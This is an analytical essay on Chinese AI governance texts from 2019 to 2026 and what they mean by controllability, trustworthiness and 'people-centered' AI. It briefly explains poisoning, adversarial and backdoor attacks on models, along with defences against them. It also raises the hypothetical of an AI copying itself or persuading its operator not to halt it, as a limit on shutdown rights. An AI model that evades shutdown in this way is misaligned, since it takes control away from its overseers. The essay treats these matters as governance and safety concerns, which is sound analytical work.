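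Zeng also worried about control. The slides quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng later told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. But the 2019 clause doesn't necessarily reflect all of these concerns, because Zeng wrote it with a team and several institutions had to accept it.

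Huang Tiejun, who later served as BAAI's president, had also thought about the subject. In 2015 he published an article about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building it and was mostly hopeful about the result, though he wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

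### The eight Governance Principles

The national expert committee issued its Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, 23 days after the Beijing launch. According to the Chinese announcement, the committee had made drafting them its main task for the year, collected suggestions online and held repeated expert discussions. So it must have started well before BAAI published its text.

The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety/security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Under the fifth, anquan kekong, the committee wanted developers to "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" and "gradually achieve auditability, supervisability, traceability, and trustworthiness", as DigiChina translates it. It also called for more robust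 systems and the ability to assess and manage their safety/security. Chinese regulators had applied the phrase anquan kekong to foreign routers and databases a few years earlier, but the committee did not mention suppliers, ownership or source code.

The table uses the bank from the previous section, which trained its own model to decide who gets a loan, as an example of what these properties might involve. Its questions are illustrations, since the committee did not define its terms.

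| Property in principle five | Question about the loan model |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Do applicants know that a model is assessing them, and on what data? |
| Explainability | Can the bank tell a rejected applicant why? |
| Auditability | Can an outside examiner check the model and its records? |
| Supervisability | Can managers or a regulator watch what it does while it is in use? |
| Traceability | Can engineers follow a bad decision back to the data or software version that caused it? |
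| Robustness | Does it still work in a recession that its training data didn't include? |
| Resistance to interference | Do its decisions hold up when the data is faulty or someone manipulates it? |

These questions, like the tests the State Council proposed in 2017, apply equally to foreign and Chinese models, so a Chinese bank could fail all of them even with a wholly Chinese model.

Principle five has two weaknesses as a definition of controllability. The word appears both in the heading and in the list beneath it, so the definition is partly circular. Most of the other listed properties only help people see what a system is doing. The bank could trace each unfair refusal to its cause and still have no quick way to stop or overrule the model. The committee didn't mention stopping or overruling a system in principle five, although both are central to the definition of human control that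 the CISS group at Tsinghua later published.

The last property in the table also differs between translations. DigiChina has "tamper-resistance", which suggests deliberate alteration. The Chinese term, kang ganraoxing (抗干扰性), means resistance to interference, which could equally be an attack or noise from a faulty sensor. *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an English version published on China Daily's website under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, has "anti-interference". This broader reading suits the context better, because the committee paired the term with robustness.

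Principle eight, on agile governance, includes the committee's commitment to continued research into the potential risks of geng gaoji (更高级) AI, literally "more advanced" or "higher-level" AI. DigiChina's translation, "increasingly advanced AI", suggests gradual progress, while "higher level of AI", on China Daily's site, suggests a distinct stage. The Chinese allows both readings, so the term could cover AGI or a small improvement to an existing system, such as a translation program.

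The sentence is otherwise very similar to the fifteenth Beijing principle. Both call for continuous research on potential risks, end with the goal of AI that is always beneficial, and come at the end of their documents. The committee may have had the Beijing text in view, or the same ideas may have been circulating among the same experts. But the committee did not use the terms AGI and superintelligence. Perhaps its members thought these too speculative for a national document, or could not agree on them, but the announcement does not settle the question. One advantage of the more general wording was that nobody had to decide whether a system counted as AGI before studying its risks.

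### Rights, societal security and other countries

In principle one, the committee made the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI development. It required developers to safeguard societal security (shehui anquan, 社会安全) and respect the rights and interests of humankind (renlei quanyi, 人类权益). DigiChina translates the second phrase as "human rights", but the standard Chinese term for human rights is renquan (人权). Quanyi is an everyday legal word for what a consumer or a shareholder may claim. The difference matters because a person can appeal to human rights against a government, while it is much less obvious who can appeal to the interests of humankind.

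The English version on China Daily's site also uses "human rights", as foreign translators did. In it, shehui anquan becomes "social security", which many English readers would take to mean pensions.

The Beijing AI Principles had covered individuals more fully. Their second principle, "for humanity", calls for sufficient respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". They do not make societal security a condition, although they say AI should serve the overall interests of mankind.

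The expert committee's 2021 Ethical Norms used renquan itself, calling for respect for human rights and humanity's fundamental interests. The same article asked people to comply with "national or regional ethics" and to put the public interest first, so a reader could still argue that collective claims take priority. China's diplomacy returned to the earlier term in October 2023, when the Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative paired societal security with renlei quanyi in nearly the same words as in 2019.

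The committee also wanted an international framework for AI based on broad consensus, but principle seven added the condition "with full respect for each country's principles and practices for AI governance". This lets Chinese officials support common standards without accepting another government's judgement of how China uses AI. Other governments could also rely on it. The Beijing AI Principles called for cooperation across regions and disciplines, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race", but included no such condition.

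### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence on 25 September 2021 and described them as a more detailed implementation of the 2019 principles. The 2021 norms set six basic requirements: to advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen accountability, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Another 18 cover specific activities. Five are for people who manage AI (such as officials who write policy), four for researchers and developers, four for suppliers, and five for users.

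The fourth basic requirement joins two words that the Beijing drafters had kept apart. Its heading is quebao kekong kexin (确保可控可信), "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". Under it, the committee gave people full power to make their own decisions and listed three rights, which CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates:

- People may accept or reject a service that AI provides.
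- They may withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time.
- They may "terminate AI system operations at any time".

The requirement ends with "ensure that AI is always under human control". Principle five of 2019 covers only what people can find out about a system, while this requirement also covers what they can do to it.

CSET's translation, "terminate," may be slightly too strong. The Chinese text of the Norms uses zhongzhi (中止), which usually means to suspend or break off. A different word with the same pronunciation, 终止, means to end something for good. On a literal reading, the committee promised a way to pause an AI system. That may be enough in many emergencies, but someone still has to decide whether to restart the system.

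In the Ethical Norms, the phrase for people's power to make their own decisions contains the word zizhu. Other texts use the same word for China's technological independence and for a machine's autonomy.

The committee gave these three rights to renlei (人类), "humans" or "humankind", but humankind as a whole cannot switch off a system. If each person affected by a system held all three rights, one rejected applicant could halt a bank's loan model for everyone else, which the committee presumably did not intend. It seems more likely that individuals may refuse or leave a service, while the right to halt a system belongs to whoever operates it or has legal authority over it, but the text doesn't draw this distinction.

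Zeng's 2020 slides include a harder case, in which food-delivery platforms in China used algorithms to plan riders' routes and delivery times. When some riders went faster, the systems required the same speed of others and penalised those who fell behind, and some riders broke traffic rules to keep up. The Ethical Norms would let a rider leave the interaction at any time, but leaving would mean giving up the job. The specific requirements help a little, since suppliers must offer users a simple way to choose or leave an AI mode, and users of AI must respect other parties' right not to use it. But the committee did not explain what a platform owes to a worker who can avoid the algorithm only by quitting.

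The heading also mentions trustworthiness, but nothing under it is specifically about trust. The committee addressed trust in Article 12, one of the requirements for developers, which expands principle five of 2019. It kept the earlier properties and added understandability, verifiability, predictability, resilience and "self-adaptation" (zi shiyingxing, 自适应性). Self-adaptation may conflict with predictability, because a system that adjusts itself to new conditions may behave in ways its developers did not test. The committee did not explain how to balance the two.

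Three other requirements affect who is in control:

- Under Article 7, people with authority over AI must keep within defined limits and must not infringe the lawful rights of individuals or organisations. This is one of the few places in the three texts where the drafters treated officials as a possible source of harm.
- Under Article 17, suppliers must monitor their systems, plan for emergencies and compensation, and be ready at any time to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with the law. These parties could be customers, but they could also be regulators or the police.
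- Under Article 20, users must not employ AI to endanger national security, public security or safety at work.

CSET observes that the committee did not specify how to enforce the Norms and mentioned no punishments. At least one foreign catalogue treats the Norms' legal status inconsistently. AGORA marks the 2019 principles as enacted, but its *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the Norms as not enacted or finalised, even though the same committee issued both and the last article of the Norms put them into effect on publication.

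### Who controls what, and how far ahead?

| | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Governance Principles, June 2019 | Ethical Norms, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must control? | Mostly developers; users operate systems as designed | Not specified; addressed to all parties | "Humans"; suppliers help "relevant parties" intervene |
| What do they control? | Risks to data, to the system and to its surroundings | AI systems, mainly by making them open to inspection | AI services and running systems, which people may refuse, leave or halt |
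| How far ahead do the drafters look? | To AGI and superintelligence, by name | To "more advanced" AI, undefined | "Always", with no mention of AGI or more advanced AI |

Between 2019 and 2021, the texts became more specific about human control, while their references to future AI became vaguer and then disappeared. The references may have disappeared partly because the committee wrote the Norms for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI, and nobody was supplying AGI in 2021. The Norms also warn against both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks, which may show some impatience with speculation. They ask managers to study AI's potential risks and set up early warnings, but do not single out more capable systems.

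"Always under human control" is nevertheless the strongest commitment on control in any of the three texts. It makes no exception for systems more capable than their operators, for which it would be hardest to keep. A user can leave a chatbot by closing a window, but a right to halt an AI system is much less useful if the system can copy itself to another computer or persuade its operator not to halt it. The committee did not say how to keep control in such a case. The rights it set out depend on the system stopping when someone tells it to, whereas the research that Zeng's team encouraged would have to examine whether it does.

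### What became binding in 2026

On 20 March 2026, MIIT and nine other departments issued the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), which took effect the same day. MIIT announced them on 3 April. The measures require organisations to carry out reviews, and they include penalties. The Chinese title uses the word banfa (办法), "measures", a common name for administrative rules. English-language state media called them a "trial guideline", as in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), which makes them sound optional.

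The measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Seven principles apply to all such work. The last, quebao kekong kexin, is the exact heading used in the 2021 Norms. The departments therefore turned a committee's recommendation into a requirement for projects.

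The content changed, however. In the final Chinese text, reviewers assess controllability and trustworthiness by asking:

1. Is the model or system robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference?
2. Can its users control, guide and intervene in its basic operations?
3. Does the organisation have a plan for continuous monitoring and another for emergencies?

Robustness and resistance to interference go back to principle five of 2019, and intervention goes back to the 2021 Norms. The criteria omit the right to refuse an AI service, the right to leave it, and the instruction to keep AI always under human control. They now put "users" (shiyongzhe, 使用者) in control rather than "humans". This is easier to check, since a reviewer can ask for a demonstration of the user's controls. But it offers no specific protection to people affected by a system that someone else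 operates, such as delivery riders and loan applicants. They have to rely on the separate fairness criteria, which include measures against "algorithmic exploitation" (suanfa yazha, 算法压榨).

The departments made other changes after publishing a draft in August 2025. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required applicants to assess ethical risks from the intended use, misuse and abuse of their technology. The final text mentions only risks from the technology's expected applications, though it adds measures for monitoring and early warning. A developer could therefore complete an application without considering how criminals might use the model. The departments also removed respect for intellectual property from the list of principles and added protection of privacy.

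To have a project reviewed, the person in charge applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, describing the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users. If the organisation has no suitable committee, it can hire an outside service centre. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and they must recheck approved projects at least about once a year. For low-risk work, two members are enough.

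A company's committee is thus judging the company's own project, and an applicant who disagrees appeals to the same committee. The departments require organisations to let committees work independently, but a committee whose members work for the company may find it hard to reject an important product. Outside experts have to re-examine only the projects on a special list. An explanation by MIIT's science and technology department describes three kinds:

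- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The third kind comes closest to the concerns about loss of control behind the long-term clauses of 2019. It would probably include a system that drives a lorry or adjusts a patient's medication without waiting for a human. But a system is listed for how independently it acts in a risky setting, not for how capable it is in general. A very capable model that only answers questions might be on the list because it can influence public opinion, not because its developers might lose control of it. The departments did not mention AGI, superintelligence or "more advanced AI" in the measures.

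Some projects on the list are exempt from the requirement to use outside experts. The exemption applies if regulators already require registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process includes ethics. MIIT presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It probably covers many public chatbots, which would leave the CAC's registration process as their main external check.

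The departments set no penalties of their own but refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. They also set no numerical thresholds like those in TC260's standard for generative AI, so each committee has to decide how much control users need over a system. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme to work out how the reviews should run, starting in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

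## How did CAICT define trustworthy AI?

The science ministry's expert committee listed properties such as robustness and traceability, but it did not explain how to build them into a system or check for them. CAICT and JD's research arm, JD Explore Academy, set out to explain this in their White Paper on Trustworthy AI. They published it on 9 July 2021, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*, eleven weeks before the expert committee issued its Ethical Norms. CAICT released the paper during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT was worried about risks including insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions, as He Wei reported in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021).

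CAICT has more influence than most research institutes because it helps ministries write policy. In a July 2021 guide to its services, it said it had played a leading role in supporting the drafting of 17 national and 112 ministerial documents since 2013.

### From security to trust

CAICT had first approached the subject through anquan. Its AI Security White Paper of 2018 divided AI security into risks, applications and management. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the main passages, the risks to cyberspace include weak points in networks and software, tampered or leaked data, defective algorithms and harmful information. The white paper also lists risks to society, such as structural unemployment, and to national security, including the security of the political system.

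CAICT used the term "applications" for AI that makes something else secure. Its examples include detecting malware, judging credit risk, censoring information and monitoring public opinion. A program that found forbidden posts quickly therefore counted as a contribution to AI security, even if the program itself had faults.

In 2018, CAICT used "controllable" in two familiar senses. It described China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, with more work on applications than on foundations, and called for "secure and controllable" sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end a "stranglehold". It also wanted the government to keep the effects of new technology on industry and society within a "controllable range". Neither sense covers how a particular system should respond when its operator wants to stop it.

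The term "trustworthy AI" came from computer scientists. He Jifeng used it in November 2017 at one of the Xiangshan Science Conferences, a series of Chinese academic meetings. His field is formal methods, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. For researchers in this field, kexin ("trustworthy") software is software that people have good technical grounds to rely on, a narrower idea than trust between people.

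An industry group, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), then turned the idea into a set of commitments in a Joint Pledge on self-discipline, on which it was consulting in June 2019. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes such alliances as platforms that the Chinese leadership set up for local governments, universities and companies as part of its AI strategy. "Self-discipline" therefore did not mean companies were acting independently of the government.

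Article 5 of the draft is headed "secure/safe and controllable". In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge, the signatories promise to ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control". The expert committee included nothing similar in principle five that month. Under Article 11, signatories would make principles such as controllability easier to measure and build the capacity to assess them. CAICT and JD cited a version of the pledge from August 2019 and kept much of its structure.

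### A method more than a property

CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) aims to translate abstract principles into technologies, products and applications, and its definition of trustworthy AI follows from that aim. CAICT restated the definition the following April in its general survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022). CAICT describes trustworthy AI as a whole set of methods for carrying out governance requirements from the industry's side, and as a "bridge" between governance and industrial practice.

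CAICT acknowledged that this changed the term's meaning. The term had described the state of a technology, product or service. Now it also covered how a company manages itself and develops and runs its systems, as well as joint industry work such as writing standards. Under CAICT's meaning, an examiner assessing the bank with its own loan model would look at the bank's records, its tests and the staff who monitor the model after launch, not just the model.

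The broader meaning suits a system whose behaviour can change with its data or surroundings, because one inspection before launch may miss later problems. But a company can carry out every procedure and still produce a bad model, in which case "trustworthy" describes the company's diligence more than the product.

CAICT and JD listed five characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table matches them with the Joint Pledge and with measures from a later chart of the same framework. Wang Yuntao of CAICT presented that chart in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023).

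| Characteristic | Article in the Joint Pledge | Some measures on the 2023 chart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | 5: secure/safe and controllable | Human takeover, robustness tests, protection against attacks on the model |
| Transparent and explainable | 6: transparent and explainable | Explanations of the system's intent, functions and algorithms |
| Data protection | 7: protect privacy | Legal review of data collection, differential privacy, monitoring of data security |
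| Clear responsibilities | 8: clarify responsibilities | Better logs, traceability tests, a compensation mechanism |
| Diversity and tolerance | 9: diversity and inclusivity | Fairness tests, comprehensive data samples |

### Where the five characteristics came from

CAICT and JD derived the list from a count of terms in 84 AI ethics documents from around the world, published in a review called *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. Wang Yuntao later summarised what such documents agree on as transparency, security, fairness, accountability and privacy protection. Four of these each correspond closely to a characteristic in the table, and the fifth, security, became "reliable and controllable".

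Control is not among the elements in that summary, so the count alone does not explain why the first characteristic is called "reliable and controllable". The name more closely matches two Chinese sources. Article 5 of the pledge requires systems to operate "securely/safely, reliably, and controllably", and Xi used the same three adjectives in October 2018. CAICT and JD kept kekao (reliable) and kekong (controllable) but left out anquan (secure/safe). Perhaps they wanted to avoid a word that CAICT had used broadly in 2018, for problems ranging from malware to unemployment, or they may have thought "reliable" was more precise.

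The order of the characteristics also follows the order of Articles 5 to 9. The alliance's list probably came first, with the international count confirming it and making it easier to present as a global consensus. The list was not unusual. The consulting firm Deloitte had published a nearly identical framework the year before, as MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) pointed out.

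Counting terms is a weak way to find out what makes a system deserve trust, because it measures how often guideline writers mention a property. They may copy each other, and may leave out a property because it is hard to discuss rather than unimportant.

In the preface, CAICT and JD Explore Academy quote the October 2018 sentence in which Xi named national security along with the three adjectives. They then cite the G20 AI Principles of June 2019, in which member governments endorsed people-centered and trustworthy AI. They thus draw on both China's leader and an international agreement to support the project.

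The body of the paper is mostly about engineering. None of the five characteristics mentions national security, which was a separate category in CAICT's 2018 paper. Readers can learn little from the quotation in the preface about what the rest of the document requires, as with other repetitions of the leader's formula. But the quotation lets government readers treat technical work, such as work on explainable models, as carrying out the leader's instruction.

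### What "reliable" requires

The technical work on the first characteristic begins with three kinds of attack that are specific to systems that learn from data.

In a poisoning attack, someone puts false examples into the training data. An attacker might add records of made-up firms that all belong to one trade and always repaid their debts, so that the bank's model learns to favour that trade.

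An adversarial attack changes a model's input without altering the model itself. The attacker looks for a small change that a person would ignore but that changes the model's answer. CAICT gives the example of patterns stuck on a road sign that make a self-driving car read "stop" as a speed limit. Glasses printed with such patterns can interfere with face recognition. According to Wang Yuntao, the Chinese company RealAI used a pair to unlock 19 mobile phones.

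In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a hidden trigger. The loan model might approve any application whose address includes a certain string of characters. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this, because the testers don't know which string to try.

The 2021 paper describes data cleaning and adversarial training as defences. In data cleaning, engineers look for suspicious examples and remove them before training. This can stop poisoning and backdoors that an attacker plants through the data, but only if the planted examples look different from the real ones. In adversarial training, engineers search, as an attacker would, for the small change that most misleads the model. They add the altered example to the training data with the correct answer and train again. The model gets better at resisting the kinds of change they tried, but it may still fail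 on others.

CAICT reported that by 2022 the focus of this research was spreading from purely digital attacks to physical ones like the altered road sign. Huawei and Baidu had also released tools for testing stability. CAICT describes these tools as based on "fuzzy theory", which probably refers to fuzz testing, where a program is fed many random or slightly damaged inputs to see when it fails.

CAICT also warned against looking only at the algorithm. A model runs on an operating system, a software framework, third-party code libraries and a set of chips, and a flaw in any of them can undo the work done to make the model trustworthy. The same concerns had been behind the 2017 network-product reviews.

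### What "controllable" requires

On control, the 2021 paper discusses the design of the whole system rather than training methods. It calls for systems that let humans take over and that have "one-button shutdown", a single control that stops the system. Companies have to plan for these before they start building. Wang Yuntao's chart also includes monitoring while the system is running, which people need in order to know when to shut it down.

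Taking over from an AI system is usually harder than shutting it down. Stopping the loan model is simple if the bank can leave applications unanswered for a day, but taking over from it requires staff who still know how to assess a loan and can see the information the model used. Shutdown is harder in a car, because cutting power to the driving system on a motorway could cause the accident that shutdown is supposed to prevent. Shutdown therefore has to bring the car to a safe stop. For a takeover, the driver needs enough warning to take the wheel.

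These measures give "controllable" a more concrete meaning than any of the 2019 principles do. They also partly settle who controls the system, since the company that builds or runs it has to provide the button. The Ethical Norms of September 2021 instead gave "humans" a right to halt AI systems. CAICT and JD were writing about what a company should build, so they did not need to settle who holds such a right.

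But control gets less technical support than the rest of the framework. Tao Dacheng, who led JD Explore Academy, offered "four rulers" for judging whether AI is trustworthy: stability, interpretability, privacy protection and fairness. CAICT lists the same four kinds of technology as the basis of trustworthy AI. None of them is about getting a system to accept interruption. The framework treats that as something engineers can simply install. This was reasonable for the products of 2021, such as face recognition and customer-service software, because they had no way of noticing a shutdown in advance or avoiding it.

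Wang Yuntao's version of the four rulers also defines stability narrowly, as the ability to resist malicious attacks. This short definition leaves out failures that no attacker caused, such as a loan model failing in a recession, though the "robustness testing" on Wang's chart could include them.

The 2021 paper also calls for third-party testing. An outside tester can try attacks that the developers did not think of and has less reason to overlook a failure. To test control, the tester could time how long it takes the operator to stop the system during a realistic task. The result would be clearer than a company's own report that its system is "controllable", which could mean many things.

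### Methods for the other characteristics

Methods for explaining a model were still at an early stage in 2022, in CAICT's judgement. It lists four approaches:

- Engineers can make pictures of what happens in the middle of a model's calculation.
- They can estimate how much each training example influenced the finished model. The bank might discover that a handful of old bankruptcies explains most of its refusals in one town.
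- They can work out which features of the input the model relied on, such as income or length of employment.
- They can build a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one in question, and then explain the simple model.

The last approach is convenient but can mislead. The simple model may give the same answer as the real one for different reasons, so a rejected applicant could receive a clear but false explanation.

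For data protection, the 2021 paper recommends federated learning and differential privacy. With federated learning, several banks can train a shared model without pooling their customers' records. Each bank trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model. With differential privacy, engineers add a measured amount of random noise, so that the result is almost the same whether or not any one person's record was included. CAICT describes the aim of such techniques as making data "usable but not visible".

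Fairness depends partly on the same data. If one group makes up a small share of the training records, the model may be less accurate for its members. CAICT suggests building more complete datasets, checking them regularly and using algorithms that include a numerical measure of fairness, but it does not specify which measure. A bank, for example, could aim for equal approval rates across groups or equal error rates, but often can't achieve both.

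"Clear responsibilities" is the least technical of the five. Logs and traceability help investigators find which part of a system failed, but they don't determine who should pay. In Article 8 of the Joint Pledge, the alliance had encouraged companies to develop new forms of insurance against harm from AI. CAICT and JD also recommended commercial AI insurance, along with more legislation.

CAICT noted in 2022 that stability, fairness and explainability may support or restrict one another, and that improving one alone could harm the rest. It called for research on how best to balance them. Random noise added to protect customers' privacy, for example, can make a model less accurate, and so less fair, for a group with few records. Since CAICT gave no order of priority, a company has to decide for itself which property to give up.

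### Who ran the tests?

Sources give different dates for the first assessments because there were two programmes. The earlier one belonged to the industry alliance, which in 2020 issued operating guidelines for trustworthy AI and then published results for a first batch of 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. CAICT described these results as an important reference for customers choosing a product.

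CAICT launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021 and called on companies to submit products, according to MacroPolo. This was three months before it published its full account of the term in the white paper.

It is hard to tell how quickly the programme grew, because CAICT's April 2022 review of the field repeated the alliance's figures from 2020 and gave no total for CAICT's own evaluations. The review also gave no pass rate for the 16 systems. Without one, customers can't judge whether a certificate shows anything more than that the company applied for it.

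CAICT has an interest in the success of testing, since it offers testing and certification alongside policy advice in its service guide. It helped define trustworthiness and advise the government on it, and then assessed companies against it. JD was in a similar position, as one of several companies that had released software tools for making AI trustworthy. Both institutions therefore had reasons to prefer properties that someone can test or sell a tool for, though this doesn't make the definition wrong.

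The white paper has also come to look more official abroad than it is, because the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies lists the industry ministry as the organisation responsible for it. The entry, titled *White Paper on Trustworthy AI*, does list the paper as non-binding.

### The passage on AGI

In their 2021 paper, CAICT and JD recommended that researchers start work early on making artificial general intelligence trustworthy, in a passage that also covers superintelligence. Zeng Yi's team had named both in the Beijing AI Principles two years earlier, while the expert committee had referred only to "more advanced" AI.

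CAICT and JD also urged researchers to explore paths to AGI, so their advice is less restrained than the "cautious approach" in CSET's English summary. This is compatible with their request for safety research, since it is hard to study the safety of a technology without some idea of how it will work. In practice, though, companies could pursue more general systems and neglect the safety research, because they have weaker commercial reasons to study risks that haven't appeared yet.

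Treating AGI separately made sense because the methods for "reliable and controllable" AI depend on the system having a limited job. Testers know which mistakes matter in a face-recognition system, but they can't list in advance all the situations that a system capable of almost any intellectual task might face. People also find it harder to take over from a system that is better at the task than they are.

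CAICT did not repeat the request in its 2022 survey. By then it was reporting that large models and their training data were growing 300-fold a year. It described models that handle text, images and speech together as a useful exploration towards making AI general, and listed this under innovation. So CAICT still discussed general AI, but as a technical goal and without the accompanying research on trust.

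### Trust and security in 2022

In its 2022 survey, CAICT kept the same five characteristics and made trustworthiness one of three directions for the whole field, alongside technological innovation and engineering practice. It expected the main task to be applying abstract principles throughout the life of an AI system.

CAICT now often joined kexin with anquan, as either kexin anquan (可信安全) or anquan kexin (安全可信), with no clear difference in meaning. Legislators had used anquan kexin in the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 for network products that a buyer could trust not to serve someone else. In 2022 CAICT used it for research on stability, explanation, privacy and fairness.

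CAICT nevertheless kept a separate security framework, intended to protect AI systems that matter to national security, the economy and social stability. The five characteristics leave out these concerns. A company using the framework first sets security goals, then works out the capabilities, technologies and management it needs to meet them.

CAICT also proposed sorting AI systems by how independently they act and how much harm they could do:

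| | Medium or low risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a human | Spelling checker | Tool that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor | Tool that advises operators of a power grid |
| Human and machine share the work | Translation with human editing | Driver assistance | Joint control of a chemical plant |
| Fully autonomous | Robot vacuum cleaner | Driverless taxi | Unsupervised control of a power grid |

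The rows and columns are CAICT's, but the examples are illustrations. CAICT proposes assessing a system's independence and danger separately. A system that only makes recommendations can be very dangerous if people usually follow its advice, and an independent one can be harmless. The special list in the 2026 ethics review measures combines independence and danger in a similar way.

CAICT's examples of harm have little to do with AI escaping human control. They include a payments company that used an algorithm to pick out 147 "unengaged" employees and dismissed them, and a smart speaker that suggested suicide to its owner. The word shikong ("loss of control") appears in a reference to the Tesla affair that had raised doubts about driver assistance. Wang Yuntao returned to the subject in 2023, citing a news outlet's tally that attributed more than 90 percent of Tesla accidents to "loss of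 control." In both cases the word has its everyday meaning, that a driver cannot control the car. The tally is poor evidence about the software, since drivers may describe an accident this way whatever caused it.

### Trustworthy algorithms in 2023

Wang Yuntao gave his presentation in March 2023, and the UN's trade and development body has published the slides. In them, he complained about "empty talk" and listed reasons why principles fail in practice. He said programmers find it hard to solve ethical problems, and critics accuse companies of publishing principles as "moral whitewashing". He also noted that experts had advised people to get dressed before using face-recognition apps, because some apps photographed users' whole bodies without telling them.

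The framework was unchanged, but Wang Yuntao applied it to two technologies that the CAC had since begun to regulate. One was recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app. He wanted users to know how the system works, have a say in it and be able to complain. He also wanted companies to break up "information cocoons", in which people see only more of what they already like, by learning from what users dislike and deliberately recommending things outside their habits. Companies should also be able to step in and make an item less prominent.

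This changes the purpose of human intervention, which in the 2021 paper is to guard against possible malfunction. A recommendation system can work as its engineers intended and still show people things that the company or a regulator doesn't want them to see. The same control serves both purposes, and engineers can't tell which one the company has in mind by testing whether the control works.

The other technology was deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or altered media such as deepfakes. Wang Yuntao recommended a visible label, so that viewers know a video is synthetic, and a hidden watermark, so that regulators can trace it. Before launch, companies should filter private and "undesirable" information out of the training data, so that the system does not learn to generate the latter. After launch, they should monitor its output continuously.

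In 2021, data cleaning was a defence against poisoning. In Wang Yuntao's slides, engineers do much the same thing to remove "undesirable" sentences. An engineer can in principle show that a false loan record makes a model less accurate, but an "undesirable" sentence may be accurate, so someone has to decide what counts as undesirable. The slides give no definition.

CAICT published another white paper on trustworthy AI on 7 July 2023, this time with Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group. They released it at a forum on large models and AI-generated content, again at the World AI Conference. BestHub, a Chinese technology site, connects the paper with a statement by the Party leadership that April, which called for developing general AI while guarding against its risks. BestHub describes trustworthy AI as a key technology for doing both.

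## What does "people-centered" promise, and to whom?

The English phrase "people-centered" translates two Chinese phrases. Yi ren wei ben (以人为本), "taking people as the root", was a slogan of Hu Jintao, who led the Communist Party from 2002 to 2012. Yi renmin wei zhongxin (以人民为中心), "taking the people as the centre", is Xi Jinping's phrase, which he first proposed in October 2015, according to Xinhua's *Xictionary* (2024). Ren can mean one person or all human beings, while renmin means "the people", the political body the Party claims to represent.

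### Persons and "the people"

In *Human-oriented and People-oriented* (2008), Yang Jinhai, a senior official in the Party's translation bureau, compared Hu's slogan yi ren wei ben, which uses ren (person), with Mao's "serve the people" (wei renmin fuwu), which uses renmin (the people). Renmin had mainly been a political term whose opposite was "the enemy", so a landlord in the 1950s was a person but not one of the people. By 2008, Yang wrote, renmin covered nearly everyone in society, but yi ren wei ben still had a wider meaning because it included human rights and the full development of each person. Yang thought some in the Party had been wrong to dismiss it as a bourgeois slogan.

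This doesn't make Hu's slogan individualist. Yang thought that under socialism it mostly meant putting the people's interests first. Hu's 2004 definition, which Yang quotes, starts with the all-round development of the person, then turns at once to the fundamental interests of "the masses". Hu promised to protect their economic, political and cultural rights and interests, and to let everyone share the results of development. The slogan was partly meant to correct officials who cared only about growth, a habit Yang calls "taking things as the root".

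The Party's proposals for the five-year plans starting in 2006 and 2011 used Hu's phrase, and the proposal for the plan starting in 2016 used Xi's, as the economist Hu Angang points out. Xi's phrase is more openly political. A 2021 bilingual glossary from Xi'an International Studies University explains it by calling the people's standpoint the Party's fundamental political position, which sets a Marxist party apart from others. The glossary translates the phrase as "a people-centered approach to development", so someone reading only the English could not tell which leader's slogan it was.

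### Which phrase do the AI texts use?

| Text | Written by | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | Science ministry's expert committee | Neither |
| White Paper on Trustworthy AI, July 2021 | CAICT and JD Explore Academy | yi ren wei ben |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | yi ren wei ben |
| Opinions on science and technology ethics, March 2022 | Offices of the Central Committee and State Council | yi renmin wei zhongxin |
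| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government, for foreign governments | yi ren wei ben |
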